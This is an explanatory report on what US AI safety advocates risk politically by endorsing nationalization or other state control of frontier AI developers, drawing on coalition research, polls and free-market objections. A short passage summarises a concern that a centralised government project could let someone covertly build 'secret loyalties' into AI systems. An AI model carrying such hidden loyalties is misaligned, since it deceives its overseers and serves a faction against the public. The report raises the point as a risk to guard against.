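# What AI safety advocates risk politically by backing state control of AI

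## What would it mean for AI safety advocates to back state control, and whose support is at stake?

AI safety advocates are people and organisations that campaign for policies to prevent catastrophic harm from advanced AI. In the United States they have mostly asked for rules on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The rules would require tests before a model's release and reports when something goes wrong, and would make developers liable for damage. Some groups also want a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability. Some advocates, and several commentators and politicians outside the movement, have gone further and asked whether governments should direct AI development themselves or own the companies that do it.

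Events in 2026 made that less of a thought experiment. In February the Department of War threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence, in order to change Anthropic's terms of service. It then designated the company a supply chain risk, as jhallard recounts in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, and Anthropic went to court. By July OpenAI had reportedly discussed giving the government 5 percent of its stock, according to Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*

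State control appeals to people who think competition pushes companies to neglect safety, because a government could tell those companies to stop. But safety advocates are few, and they won their largest victory in Congress alongside people who agree with one another on little else. Some of those allies distrust federal power at least as much as they distrust AI companies. If safety advocates back state control, allies could withdraw their support on other goals, and one party could turn away because the cause has come to look like the other party's.

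### Forms of government involvement

State control here means government power to direct what frontier developers build or release, through ownership, through orders or by running the work itself. "Nationalization" is a poor name for this whole range. *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, in The Cairo Review, says the term "can obscure as much as it clarifies". The table lists the main forms of state control from weakest to strongest.

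| Form | What the government can do | State control? |
|---|---|---|
| Testing and licensing | Evaluate models; under a licence, keep a model that fails off the market | No, unless officials can refuse a model at will |
| Security requirements | Set rules for guarding models, vetting staff and screening customers | No |
| Equity stake | Collect part of the profits; with votes, block or press for decisions | Only with votes, board seats or a veto |
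| Legal compulsion | Order a company to supply, change or withhold a model | Yes |
| Federal AGI project | Run or direct the building of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across most intellectual work | Yes |
| Nationalization | Own a company, or a controlling share of it | Yes |

The order is rough. Half of a company's stock, with votes attached, gives the government more lasting power than a single legal order does.

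Most of what safety groups ask for falls in the top two rows. Of these requests, licensing is the hard one to classify. A licence is ordinary regulation, much like drug approval, if an agency applies published criteria to every company and courts can review its decisions. But whatever the statute calls it, officials are commanding the company if they can withhold a licence for any reason.

This report counts a ban on superintelligence as regulation, though it doesn't fit the scale neatly. A ban is stricter than a licence, but it gives no official the power to choose what gets built, because it forbids everyone, including federal agencies, from building a class of system. Enforcing the ban may still give officials some of that power, since someone has to monitor the chips.

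Proposals for public equity stakes in AI companies differ on whether the government should vote its shares. Kalash favours small passive holdings in a public fund, separate from any ministry that regulates or buys AI, with capped or suspended voting rights and no special power over what models produce. The public would receive money, but officials would have little or no say in how the companies are run. Senator Bernie Sanders's bill of June 2026 would give half the stock of the largest AI companies to a commission that would vote the shares to block harmful decisions, according to his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*.

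A federal AGI project could leave the private companies in business, hire them as contractors or absorb them. The Genesis Mission, a federal programme that applies AI to scientific research, partly resembles such a project.

Soft nationalization is growing government control through contracts, security rules, equity stakes and legal orders, without full ownership. It can move through several rows of the table. It might begin with a federal liaison officer inside a lab, continue with the vetting of customers and approval for large training runs, and end with government seats on the board. Each step addresses a particular security concern, and none looks like a takeover. The reasons to expect this route are largely practical. Some frontier labs belong to companies worth trillions of dollars and are closely integrated with the rest of the business, US policymakers like private competition, and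 narrower powers would probably give policymakers most of the security they want. Kalash, who counts subsidies and dependence on government contracts as early stages of nationalization, thinks the process has already begun.

Advocates could end up supporting state control without deciding to. For example, a group might back a security standard that is later amended to include a federal veto over releases. Allies who accepted the standard might not accept the veto, and they may not remember that the group had asked only for the standard.

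### What safety advocates have said about it

Few safety writers have examined the stronger forms of state control at length. One exception is *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024, updated March 2025), a research note from Forethought, a group that studies the transition to advanced AI. It compares having one Western project with having several, on three counts.

Merging the Western projects would end the competition between them. The gain may be modest, since regulation could also temper that competition, and rivals have some reason to scrutinize each other's systems and compete on safety. The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. Pooling all Western computing power could lengthen the US lead and allow a pause at the dangerous moment. But China might centralize in response, and it would be hard to slow down a project that politicians had promoted as a way to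 beat China.

The effect on security is similarly unclear. A single project would have fewer systems to defend and more government help in defending them, but it would also be a more valuable target, which might attract earlier and more serious attacks.

Forethought leans against centralization mainly because it would concentrate power. A single project would have no Western rival with the expertise and motive to expose its misconduct. It would also have less commercial reason to sell its best systems to others, and it would sit closer to the president. Forethought argues that this raises the risk of a coup because, with few outside experts able to check, someone could more easily build secret loyalties into the AI systems. Designers could add market mechanisms and checks and balances, but a government can reverse such policies more easily than it can abolish a competitor. Forethought's best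 guess is that centralization is "probably net bad", but it is very uncertain and warns only against being very confident that centralizing would be good.

The argument is strongest against a federal AGI project that replaces the private ones. It is weaker against the government taking a voting stake in each of several companies, because they would remain separate competitors, though the government, as their common shareholder, might not want them to compete very hard.

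Forethought has also given reasons in favour of a government-led project. *AGI and World Government* argues that if the first AGI project leads to a world government, it becomes more desirable for the project to be government-led rather than private, and for a coalition of democracies to run it under an explicitly temporary arrangement. The paper favours a multilateral project over a purely American one. The two pieces are compatible, but an opponent could easily quote Forethought in support of government-run AGI.

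Andrea Miotti, founder of the campaign group ControlAI, has gone further. He has proposed an international consortium with an exclusive mandate over critical frontier research, which would run "the world's only artificial general intelligence project". This description comes from The Dossier's *AI Doomers Agree on One Thing*, a hostile commentary of November 2026. It also attacks the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) for proposing an agreement between the US and China to gather AI chips into declared facilities and monitor their use. Miotti's consortium is state control on an international scale, while MIRI's agreement is closer to an enforced ban. The commentary treats both as attempts to take power from individuals and give it to a central authority, so the distinction between regulation and state control, which seems important within the movement, may matter little to some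 of its audience.

US safety groups' campaigns late in 2026 were not about public ownership. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* describes two of them. The center led a public statement against Anthropic, with more than 1,000 signatories, on the eve of the company's stock market launch in November. On 12 November, four advocacy groups, including the Alliance for Secure AI, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX over the risk of losing control of AI systems. The bipartisan policy groups that work on Capitol Hill, such as Americans for Responsible Innovation and the AI Policy Network, appear to have taken no public position on ownership.

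The open calls for nationalization have come from people other than AI safety advocates. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, published on 30 October 2026, the journalist Spencer Ackerman likens AI to a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not hold. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, published in August on security technologist Bruce Schneier's blog, Schneier on Security, proposes that the government turn the two companies into national labs under democratic control, but only if they fail in the financial markets.

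The political losses that safety advocates risk by backing state control are mostly possible future ones. No major US safety group appears to have campaigned for nationalization and then lost allies over it. We can only infer what such a group would lose from how possible allies react to similar proposals from other people, and from what those allies have said they want.

### Four groups of possible allies

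Libertarians and free-market conservatives want government to leave technology largely alone. One free-market think tank, the R Street Institute, has already published an objection to state control. Adam Thierer's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists safety first among the justifications that people always offer for managing or owning a powerful technology. Some politicians in this camp, including Senator Rand Paul of Kentucky, sided with safety advocates in opposing a federal attempt to stop states from regulating AI, but the two groups have not shared a view about AI risk.

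Civil-liberties groups have been closer and more regular partners. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) has contested every federal move since December 2025 to override state AI laws, as Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) records. When Colorado replaced its AI Act with a weaker law in May 2026, EPIC objected, as any safety group might have, to the loss of "many important safety and testing requirements".

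Open-source advocates want AI models to have open weights, meaning that developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone can run or modify the model. This is a continuing source of friction with AI safety advocates, because nobody can recall a model once it is released. But both groups fear that a handful of companies will end up controlling AI.

National security hawks judge AI mainly by what it does for American power against China. Hawks and safety advocates both want developers to guard their models from theft, but for partly different reasons. Hawks want to preserve the US lead, while many advocates worry more about dangerous systems spreading to anyone who can copy them.

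### The cross-party alliance since 2025

The alliance took shape over a few weeks in the summer of 2025. Republicans had put a ten-year moratorium on AI regulation by individual states into the One Big Beautiful Bill, President Trump's budget package, and the House had passed it before many people noticed. (State control here means control by the federal government.) In *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*, Woolf describes the opposition that followed from Democratic-aligned senators such as Ed Markey and Sanders, union leaders, religious conservatives, and right-wing populists such as Steve Bannon and Marjorie Taylor Greene. Seventeen Republican governors signed a letter against the provision.

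Republicans could have passed the bill in the Senate without Democratic votes, but Josh Hawley, Rand Paul and Ron Johnson rebelled over the moratorium. Ted Cruz negotiated a compromise with Marsha Blackburn that would have cut the moratorium to five years, but the deal collapsed after Bannon and others angrily contacted her office. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip the provision out. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network told Woolf he could not recall a comparable defeat for the tech industry in recent years.

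Safety advocates were on the winning side, but not everyone on that side was motivated by safety. Greene called the moratorium a violation of state rights. The governors wrote in their letter that they supported Trump's vision of American AI dominance but could not accept a provision that "takes away states' powers to protect our citizens". Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, wanted to save a child-protection law she had just helped pass, and told Woolf that she still favoured light regulation. These people objected to Washington taking power from the states. A federal AGI project would not repeal any state laws, but it would also concentrate power in Washington, and nothing in their stated reasons suggests that they would welcome that.

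The fight then continued, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) recounts. An executive order of December 2025 set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws, and in March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In June, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released a House draft that would have overridden some state laws for three years. One safety group objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Obernolte and Trahan introduced their bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July. On 19 November, with Democrats about to take over the House, Trahan released an outline of a revision that would let more protective state laws survive.

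The alliance defending state authority still held at the end of 2026. At a panel on 1 December, Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative from Utah, and Alan Butler of EPIC both resisted broad federal preemption, as Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. But Fiefia said the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines. Nine days earlier, governors of both parties in the National Governors Association had also agreed that Washington should oversee national and international risks, according to PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*. This leaves advocates more room than the moratorium fight alone would suggest, because defenders of state authority will accept a federal role in the risks that safety advocates care most about. But they have accepted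 only federal oversight, which is far less than command or ownership.

### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

The alliance's fullest common text is *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a set of 33 principles that several safety, labour, religious and progressive groups met in New Orleans to ratify. The Future of Life Institute, a long-established AI safety organisation, announced it on 4 March 2026. The launch notice, *“This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition* (Hardin, 2026), names supporters as far apart as the Institute for Family Studies and the Progressive Democrats of America. By late November, 908 individuals and 313 organisations had signed the declaration. The individuals include Bannon, President Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, and the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio. The organisations include the safety groups ControlAI, Pause AI and Encode,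 the democracy and civil-rights group Common Cause, and OpenMined, which builds open-source privacy software.

No principle mentions public ownership. Four of them bear on it anyway.

"No AI Monopolies" rules out monopolies that concentrate power, stifle innovation and imperil entrepreneurship. The wording does not distinguish public monopolies from private ones, so it would cover a federal project that had no competitors. A public stake in several competing companies would be allowed, at least at first. But Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026) warns that a government shareholder would gain when company values rose, which would give it a reason to suppress competition and remove regulations.

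"No Corporate Welfare" bars government bailouts and exemptions from oversight. Whether a takeover is a bailout depends on who gets paid. If the government bought out a failing developer's shareholders at a generous price, most signatories would probably call that a bailout. Sanders's stock levy isn't one, because it pays shareholders nothing and leaves later losses with the companies. The kind of conditional nationalization that Schneier on Security proposed in August might or might not count as a bailout.

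The clause on regulatory capture is aimed at companies, which must not have undue influence over the rules that govern them. Read strictly, it does not cover a government that owns shares. But an agency is captured when it serves the interests it is supposed to check, and this can happen without any lobbying if the regulator's government profits from the regulated company. Kalash proposes firmly separating the government's roles as shareholder, customer and regulator. A plan for state control without that separation would follow the clause's wording but go against its purpose.

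Under the principle on major transitions, decisions about AI's role in work, society and civic life need democratic support, "not unilateral corporate or government decree". An order under the Defense Production Act, or an AGI project that a president set up by executive order, would be hard to reconcile with this because it would be unilateral. An act of Congress that created a public body after open debate might satisfy the principle. The objection is to how the government acquires control, so it applies to a modest order as much as to a sweeping one.

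The declaration also calls for AI's benefits to be shared broadly, which helps the case for a public stake. But it calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that this can be done safely and strong public support for it, which would rule out a federal project to build it first. As a whole, the text leaves room for some forms of public ownership and very little for a federal race to AGI. It does not bind its signatories, and a broad declaration attracts signatures partly by leaving hard questions unaddressed. Still, an advocate who signed it and then endorsed a single government project would have to justify that to the other 312 organisations.

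### What the accompanying poll measured

The Future of Life Institute also sponsored an online survey of 1,004 likely voters, conducted on 19 and 20 February 2026. The sample was weighted by gender, race, education, age and 2024 presidential vote, with a margin of error of 4.7 percentage points (Future of Life Institute, *New Poll*, 2026). Respondents chose between paired statements and rated their agreement with individual principles.

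On the broadest pair of statements, 80% preferred a future in which humans stay in charge and companies answer for harms, while 10% preferred fast progress with few rules. Among Harris voters, 89% chose the first statement, as did 73% of Trump voters. Separately, 69% agreed that superintelligence should be prohibited until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely, and 9% disagreed.

These margins are large, and the support from both parties' voters is the most useful part for advocates. But the sponsor is a campaigning organisation, and the winning statement combined a long list of popular goals, including protection for children and strong privacy rights. Respondents did not have to weigh any of them against a drawback, such as a larger federal role.

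The published results include no question on public ownership, government shareholding or a federal AGI project. The closest question was about monopolies: 69% wanted to prevent them and see AI's benefits shared broadly, while 16% thought that concentration is natural and that policy should not punish size with antitrust or forced sharing. Voters in the 69% might want the companies broken up, taxed or partly owned by the public, but the question did not distinguish between these remedies. Bannon's listeners and Sanders's supporters could therefore have given the same answer while favoring quite different policies.

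## How can backing one remedy cost a campaign its allies?

People can agree about a danger for a long time before a proposed remedy shows them how far apart they are. In early December 2025 Senator Sanders published an article in the Guardian about the dangers of AI. Muldowney (2025), in *Bernie Sanders Falls for Mathy-Maths and Doomer Gloom*, criticised him for giving AI's boosters a platform. Donald Kendal of the Heartland Institute, a free-market think tank, was more welcoming in The Blaze's *When Bernie Sanders and I agree on AI, America had better pay attention* (2025). Kendal calls himself a conservative advocate of limited government and had opposed Sanders in nearly every major fight of the past decade, but he shared Sanders's alarm about the unaccountable power of tech companies, forecasts that automation could displace nearly 100 million American jobs in ten years, and threats to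 privacy and civil liberties.

Kendal also noticed that the article contained no real policy proposals, and he suspected that the two of them "would quickly diverge on the solutions". He was reluctant to call for new regulation, though he thought neither the market nor Congress could ignore the problem. He wanted constitutional guarantees such as free speech and due process built into AI systems, to protect people from governments as well as companies.

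The Blaze published the column on 12 December. Four days later Sanders said he would push for a moratorium on building data centres. His bill to put half the stock of the largest AI companies under a public commission followed in June 2026, and in September he announced legislation to ban superintelligence permanently, as Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports. Kendal wrote before Sanders made any of these proposals, so he was agreeing with a diagnosis that did not yet include a remedy.

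AI safety advocates who campaign mainly on the danger, or for modest rules, benefit from the same vagueness. If they endorse state control, some allies might leave because the remedy conflicts with their basic beliefs about government. Others might dislike the remedy so much that they begin to doubt the danger, or conclude that the cause now belongs to the other party. Researchers have studied each reaction, but most of their work concerns the environment and welfare, so applying it to AI takes some guesswork.

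### Conflict over the role of government

The political scientist Paul Sabatier helped develop the advocacy coalition framework, a theory of how groups with similar beliefs work together over a decade or more to change policy. *The Advocacy Coalition Framework* (Sabatier and Weible, 2007) sorts political beliefs into three levels. Deep core beliefs are general convictions about human nature, which values matter most, and the proper role of governments and markets. People form them largely in childhood and seldom change them. Policy core beliefs apply those convictions to a whole field, such as water policy in California. They include beliefs about how serious the field's problems are and how much authority government should have over it, and they are also very hard to change. Secondary beliefs cover details such as the rules or budget of a single programme, and people revise them more easily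 because less is at stake.

Opponents can sometimes agree on a measure without changing their minds about the larger dispute. Around Lake Tahoe, one side wants to develop the land and the other wants to preserve it, but Sabatier and Weible suggest that both might accept limits on building on steep slopes, where erosion is severe.

In AI policy, the number of days a developer has to report an incident is a secondary matter. If one ally wants three days and another wants fifteen, they can settle on a week. Whether the federal government should own or command the developer is a policy core question, and for many people close to a deep core one. Negotiators could reduce a proposed government stake from 50 percent to 20, but this would not satisfy someone who thinks the government shouldn't own AI companies at all.

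The framework also suggests how a break might develop. People interpret new information through their existing beliefs and remember defeats better than victories, so they tend to see opponents as more powerful and more malicious than they are. Sabatier and Weible call this "the devil shift". A conservative who works with a safety group on a narrow bill can ignore the group's wider views while the bill doesn't depend on them. Once the group endorses nationalization, the conservative may come to see its older proposals, such as licensing, as steps towards a takeover. Joint planning then feels risky, and the conservative might act separately on the same issue or stop helping. A coalition cost is the support a campaign loses in this way from allies on its other goals. This sequence of events is an inference from the framework, since no major safety group has yet tested it.

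The groups that defeated the moratorium on state AI laws in 2025 hardly count as an advocacy coalition under Sabatier and Weible's definition, which requires members to share policy core beliefs as well as coordinate their work. These groups seem to have agreed to oppose the moratorium without sharing many of those beliefs. The alliance was easy to assemble because nobody had to give up a conviction to join, but its members had little shared belief to fall back on if one of them took a position that alarmed the others.

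Sabatier and Weible note that although conservatives generally prefer market solutions, some accept much more government intervention on water pollution than on other issues because they recognise that polluters harm other people. An AI catastrophe would also mostly harm people outside the company that caused it, so the same argument might persuade some conservatives, though it supports regulation better than state ownership.

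Interests can also outweigh beliefs. Research on offshore oil leasing found that self-interest mattered more to organisations with money at stake than to ideological ones. Another study found that political actors gave up some core beliefs for party unity and votes. So the framework probably predicts the behaviour of a libertarian think tank or a civil-liberties group better than that of a senator facing re-election.

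Scholars still use the framework, as in the case studies that Jenkins-Smith and Weible (2025) collect in *The Advocacy Coalition Framework*, though they have also criticised and revised it. The main difficulty in applying it to AI is that the alliance is less than two years old. Some members may not have decided what they think about government control of AI, and advocates might still persuade them.

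### Solution aversion

Solution aversion is the tendency to doubt a problem when the proposed remedy conflicts with one's politics. People who accept that a problem is serious come under pressure to accept the remedy too. If they dislike the remedy, they can relieve that pressure by doubting the problem, perhaps without realizing it.

*Solution Aversion* (Campbell and Kay, 2014) reports four studies of the idea, three of them experiments. The experiments covered climate change, lung-damaging air pollution, and violent crime, with between 120 and about 200 participants each. In the climate experiment, Republicans and Democrats all read the same statement that global temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees in the 21st century. Some then evaluated a policy based on a carbon tax or other regulation, while others evaluated a free-market policy that emphasized innovative green technology.

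Duke Today's *Denying Problems When We Don't Like the Solutions* (2014) reports that 22% of Republicans who saw the regulatory policy believed temperatures would rise at least as much as the statement claimed, compared with 55% of those who saw the market policy. Democrats' beliefs did not depend on the policy. In the crime experiment, the effect appeared on the other side. When the proposed remedy for violent home break-ins was looser gun laws, participants who favoured gun control were more likely to play down how often break-ins happen.

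The 33-point gap is very large, and it comes from a small sample, only part of which was Republican. Later research on climate messages found much smaller effects. *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages* (Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2026) reran three highly cited messaging strategies with 3,216 people and found limited evidence that they persuade anyone. The team, which includes Campbell and Kay themselves, then tested the ten most-cited strategies on 13,544 Americans. Six of them shifted several attitudes by between 1 and 4 percentage points, and none increased donations. The effects also varied little between the parties, although theories of targeted messaging predict that they should. These results are about climate messages in general, so they don't refute solution aversion, but they suggest that advocates should expect a few sentences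 about a remedy to have an effect much smaller than 33 points.

If solution aversion applies to AI, endorsing state control could lead people who had taken the danger seriously to doubt it. That could do more damage than losing an ally, because every other safety policy depends on people taking the danger seriously. One reason AI may be more vulnerable to this than climate change is that experts disagree widely about how likely a catastrophe is, so anyone who wants to doubt the danger can cite a respected expert.

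Campbell and Kay trace Republican doubts about environmental problems partly to the remedies people discuss most, but no single remedy dominates discussion of AI risk yet. One group's endorsement of nationalization would probably not change this, though a campaign by the whole movement might.

Disliking a remedy also doesn't always lead people to deny the problem. *Socialists are the new Luddites* (2025), a HotAir article by a conservative who professes to detest socialism, rejected Sanders's moratorium on data centres but granted that Sanders had "a legitimate point". It helped that Sanders had quoted warnings from Elon Musk and Bill Gates. This is one writer's reaction, and a halt to construction is quite different from public ownership.

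### Party cues

Campbell told VICE News that solution aversion is "about ideology not about party membership". Party cues are a separate mechanism, in which people who know where their party stands on a proposal often adopt its position, whatever the proposal contains.

Cohen (2003), in *Party Over Policy*, tested this with welfare policy. In the first of four studies, he gave 48 liberal and 31 conservative students, all with strong views about welfare, an invented newspaper report about a proposed state programme. In one version the programme paid a family with one child almost $800 a month and provided full medical insurance, food stamps and college tuition. In the other it paid $250 a month and provided only partial insurance. According to the report, either 95% of House Democrats and 10% of House Republicans supported the programme, or the reverse.

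On a seven-point scale, liberal students' support for the benefits programme averaged 5.46 when Democrats backed it and 3.15 when Republicans did. Conservative students' support averaged 5.49 with Republican backing and 2.69 with Democratic backing. The generosity of the benefits had no direct effect on either group's support. Yet the students said their party's position had influenced their views only slightly, and far less than the details of the proposal.

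In the second study, liberals who saw no party labels preferred the generous programme to the harsh one, by 4.75 to 3.31. Those who saw labels preferred a harsh Democratic programme to a generous Republican one, by 5.00 to 3.20, and the labels influenced liberals who knew more about welfare just as much. In a third study, conservatives who saw both programmes side by side showed the same kind of reversal.

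The fourth study comes closest to explaining the effect. Cohen described a job-training programme to 49 liberal students and asked them to write an editorial for or against it. Of those given no party information, 76% wrote in favour. Of those told that Democrats opposed the programme, 71% wrote against it. This second group also used their party's position to fill in what the description left vague. They thought the programme was less generous, imagining, for example, menial work where the others imagined decent wages.

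State control of AI can take very different forms. A "public stake" could mean a passive fund that pays dividends or a commission that can veto a model's release. If the best-known sponsor is Sanders, who sits with the Democrats in the Senate, Republican voters may assume the most intrusive version and then assume that AI safety as a whole means the same thing. The cause would then lose Republican support because people identify it with the Democrats.

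Cohen's design probably exaggerates how much party cues would influence views on AI, because he chose committed partisans and described parties that were almost unanimous, whereas both parties are divided over AI. NOMIS Foundation's *Policy over party* (2026) describes work by Ryan McKay and a colleague, who found that people relied less on party cues when they had clear information about a policy. Urging them to think harder made no measurable difference. But party influence also appears outside the laboratory. In *Partisan Influence on Policy Preferences in Retrenching the Welfare State*, Nemčok, Wass and Vesa used two real reforms in Finland as a natural experiment and found that voters' preferences moved towards what their own party had done.

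Cohen also found, without predicting it, that students of both ideologies rated a programme more favourably when its backers were unexpected. With Republican backing, the generous programme scored 4.94 and the harsh one 3.70. The effect of Democratic backing for the harsh programme was weaker and only marginally significant. A Republican who proposed public stakes in AI companies might therefore get a better hearing than Sanders does. Solution aversion implies that changing the sponsor would not help, since a committed libertarian should dislike public ownership whoever proposes it. Finding a different sponsor is therefore more likely to help advocates keep an ally who is reacting to the sponsor than one who objects to the policy itself.

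Surveys find that views on governing AI differ by party. In 2022 and 2023, Republican local officials were less supportive than Democrats of government regulation of AI, according to *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025). *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that Democratic supporters in the US and Green supporters in Germany were more likely than other parties' supporters to favour all four ways of moderating AI systems it covers. This pattern is consistent with people taking cues from their party, but it would also appear if Republicans simply liked regulation less. To separate the explanations, an experimenter would have to describe the same AI danger to everyone and vary only the remedy, or only the party proposing it.

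### Adding up gains and losses

An endorsement can also win supporters, so a campaign needs some way to compare gains with losses. One crude method is to give each group a value, meaning how much its active help is worth to the campaign's other goals, and a probability that it will give that help. The effect of the endorsement on each group is then:

value × (probability after − probability before)

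The campaign adds these up across all the groups. Every number in the table below is invented.

| Group | Value of active help | Probability before | Probability after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free-market conservatives | 30 | 0.20 | 0.05 | −4.5 |
| Civil-liberties groups | 20 | 0.50 | 0.35 | −3.0 |
| Open-source advocates | 10 | 0.10 | 0.05 | −0.5 |
| National security hawks | 40 | 0.20 | 0.25 | +2.0 |
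| Progressives who want public ownership | 25 | 0.30 | 0.50 | +5.0 |
| Total | | | | −1.0 |

On these figures the endorsement does slightly more harm than good. But if the probability for national security hawks rises to 0.30 instead of 0.25, their contribution doubles to +4.0 and the total becomes +1.0. A difference of five percentage points in one estimate reverses the result, and nobody can estimate these probabilities that precisely.

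The starting probabilities matter just as much. Free-market conservatives account for the largest loss in the table because they had a 20% chance of helping. If the chance had been only 5%, even a complete break would subtract just 30 × 0.05, or 1.5 points, and the total would be +2.0 with the other rows unchanged. So before advocates count a group's angry response as a loss, they should check whether the group had been signing their letters or lobbying for their bills.

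But groups that weren't helping can still become opponents. Suppose the endorsement also makes free-market conservatives 10 percentage points more likely to campaign against safety bills, and their opposition does as much harm as their help would do good. That subtracts another 3 points and brings the total back to −1.0.

The method treats the groups as independent, which is probably its worst simplification. If party cues work as Cohen found, the arrival of prominent progressives could itself drive conservatives away, so a campaign could not gain the 5 points in the last row without worsening the first row. The sum also values each bit of help equally, although in Congress a few votes may decide a bill or make no difference. It also leaves out any damage to advocates' credibility as experts.

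## Would libertarians and free-market conservatives break with safety advocates?

In June 2026, with Sanders's stock levy before the Senate and President Trump talking about a public stake in AI companies, three free-market think tanks published objections: the R Street Institute, the Competitive Enterprise Institute (CEI) and the Cato Institute. They criticized politicians and AI companies. The R Street Institute's list of those proposing "AI socialism" includes progressives, conservative populists, national security hawks and the companies themselves, but not safety groups. Any account of how these think tanks would treat a safety group that made such a proposal is therefore an inference. They would almost certainly oppose the proposal, but it is less clear whether the group would lose any help it currently gets.

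### The free-market case against state control

R Street sees competition as the way an economy discovers which ideas work. Some of today's leading AI companies were unknown to the public a few years ago, and no official could have picked them in advance. A government that owned part of the leading companies would have to decide which companies and technical approaches to support, and bureaucracies tend to preserve what already exists. In *Government Ownership Isn't the Answer to AI Anxiety*, Cato analysts Huddleston and DeHaven (2026) recall when the press declared Yahoo the winner of the search wars and asked whether MySpace would ever lose its monopoly. A government that had invested in either company would have had a reason to keep it dominant.

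The second objection is cronyism. The R Street Institute relies on the economist Alfred Kahn, who wrote in 1971 that a commission responsible for an industry's performance gradually comes to equate the public interest with the interests of existing companies. President Carter later brought Kahn in to deal with this problem at the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated airline routes and fares, and Kahn concluded that only abolishing the board would help. R Street expects AI companies with a government shareholder to compete for officials' favour in the same way. In its *Statement on the Trump administration's proposed stake in OpenAI*, Adam Thierer adds that the leading labs are still unprofitable, and that if an AI bubble burst, companies with a government stake might ask taxpayers to rescue them.

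R Street also worries about speech. The Trump administration used its special stake in U.S. Steel to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois, and officials with similar power over an AI company could press it to change its models' answers.

The Competitive Enterprise Institute's main concern is that a small government stake would grow into control. In *The Trump-Sanders plan to nationalize AI*, it writes, "Government participation in profits inevitably becomes government participation in direction." It thinks the distinction between public and private decisions starts to disappear once the government is a company's regulator, customer and shareholder at once.

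David Sacks made the most partisan version of the speech argument on 5 June. *Former AI czar calls Sanders' proposal for government equity a 'stupidity tax'* (Ma, 2026) reports that Sacks told conservatives who fear a central bank digital currency to fear a "central government AI" even more. He said such a system could rewrite history, enforce ideological conformity and make people's benefits depend on approved behaviour, and he predicted that someone would turn it against conservatives. The argument is effective with Republicans because it leads them to imagine the next Democratic administration controlling whatever they build now.

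Sacks was no longer the White House AI czar when he wrote this, and he was speaking for himself. Reuters had reported on 26 March that he was leaving the post to co-chair the president's council of science and technology advisers. Later on the day Sacks wrote, Trump told reporters that he expected to discuss a "partnership" with the AI companies.

### Which forms of state control the objections fit

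Critics often raise these objections together, but some apply only to government ownership of existing companies. The table compares government stakes in those companies with a federal AI project operating alongside them.

| Objection | Stakes in existing companies | Federal project alongside private companies |
|---|---|---|
| Less competition | Yes, if the government favours the companies it part-owns | Partly: rivals continue, but the project bids against them for chips and engineers |
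| Cronyism | Yes | Yes, over contracts and sites |
| Political control of speech | Mainly with votes or a veto | Only if the public relies on the project's models |
| Slide from profits to control | Yes | No: the government directs the project from the start |
| Seizure of property | Only if owners don't consent or receive fair payment | No |
| Bailouts | Yes | No, though taxpayers fund the project anyway |

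A project that absorbed the private companies would face nearly every objection in the table at once.

CEI's word "inevitably" is stronger than the examples support. The U.S. Steel stake gave the government special powers over the company, so it shows what officials do when they have a veto. After the 2008–09 bailout, the Treasury was a controlling shareholder in GM and a direct shareholder in Chrysler, and both companies faced political lobbying over which dealerships and plants to close (Huddleston and DeHaven, *AI Should Answer to Users, Not Washington*, 2026). A passive fund differs from these cases, and the 5 percent stake that OpenAI has reportedly discussed would go into a vehicle modelled on Alaska's oil fund, which pays dividends to the state (Ziady, *OpenAI in talks to give Trump administration a 5% stake*, 2026).

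Even a passive stake gives the government a conflict of interest between its roles as shareholder and regulator, a concern Huddleston and DeHaven also raise. Safety advocates have at least as much reason as libertarians to worry about this, because the rule a regulator hesitates to enforce could be a safety rule.

The property objection depends on how the government gets its shares. Huddleston and DeHaven cite their colleague Ilya Somin, who argues that taking half of a company's stock without payment would probably violate the Fifth Amendment. Buying the stock at market price would avoid that problem. But Huddleston and DeHaven doubt that a company can transfer shares voluntarily when the government also controls its contracts, permits and antitrust cases.

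A federal project avoids the property problem, but free-market groups still object to it. In *The government has no business in AI* (Washington Examiner, 2026), CEI economist Jeremy Nighohossian opposes a proposed "public option", a government AI model that would compete with private ones. He expects it to be obsolete before it is finished. The government would have to outbid the richest companies in history for engineers, he argues, while legislators fought over where to put the data centres. He adds that whoever held power could influence which news sources the model trusted.

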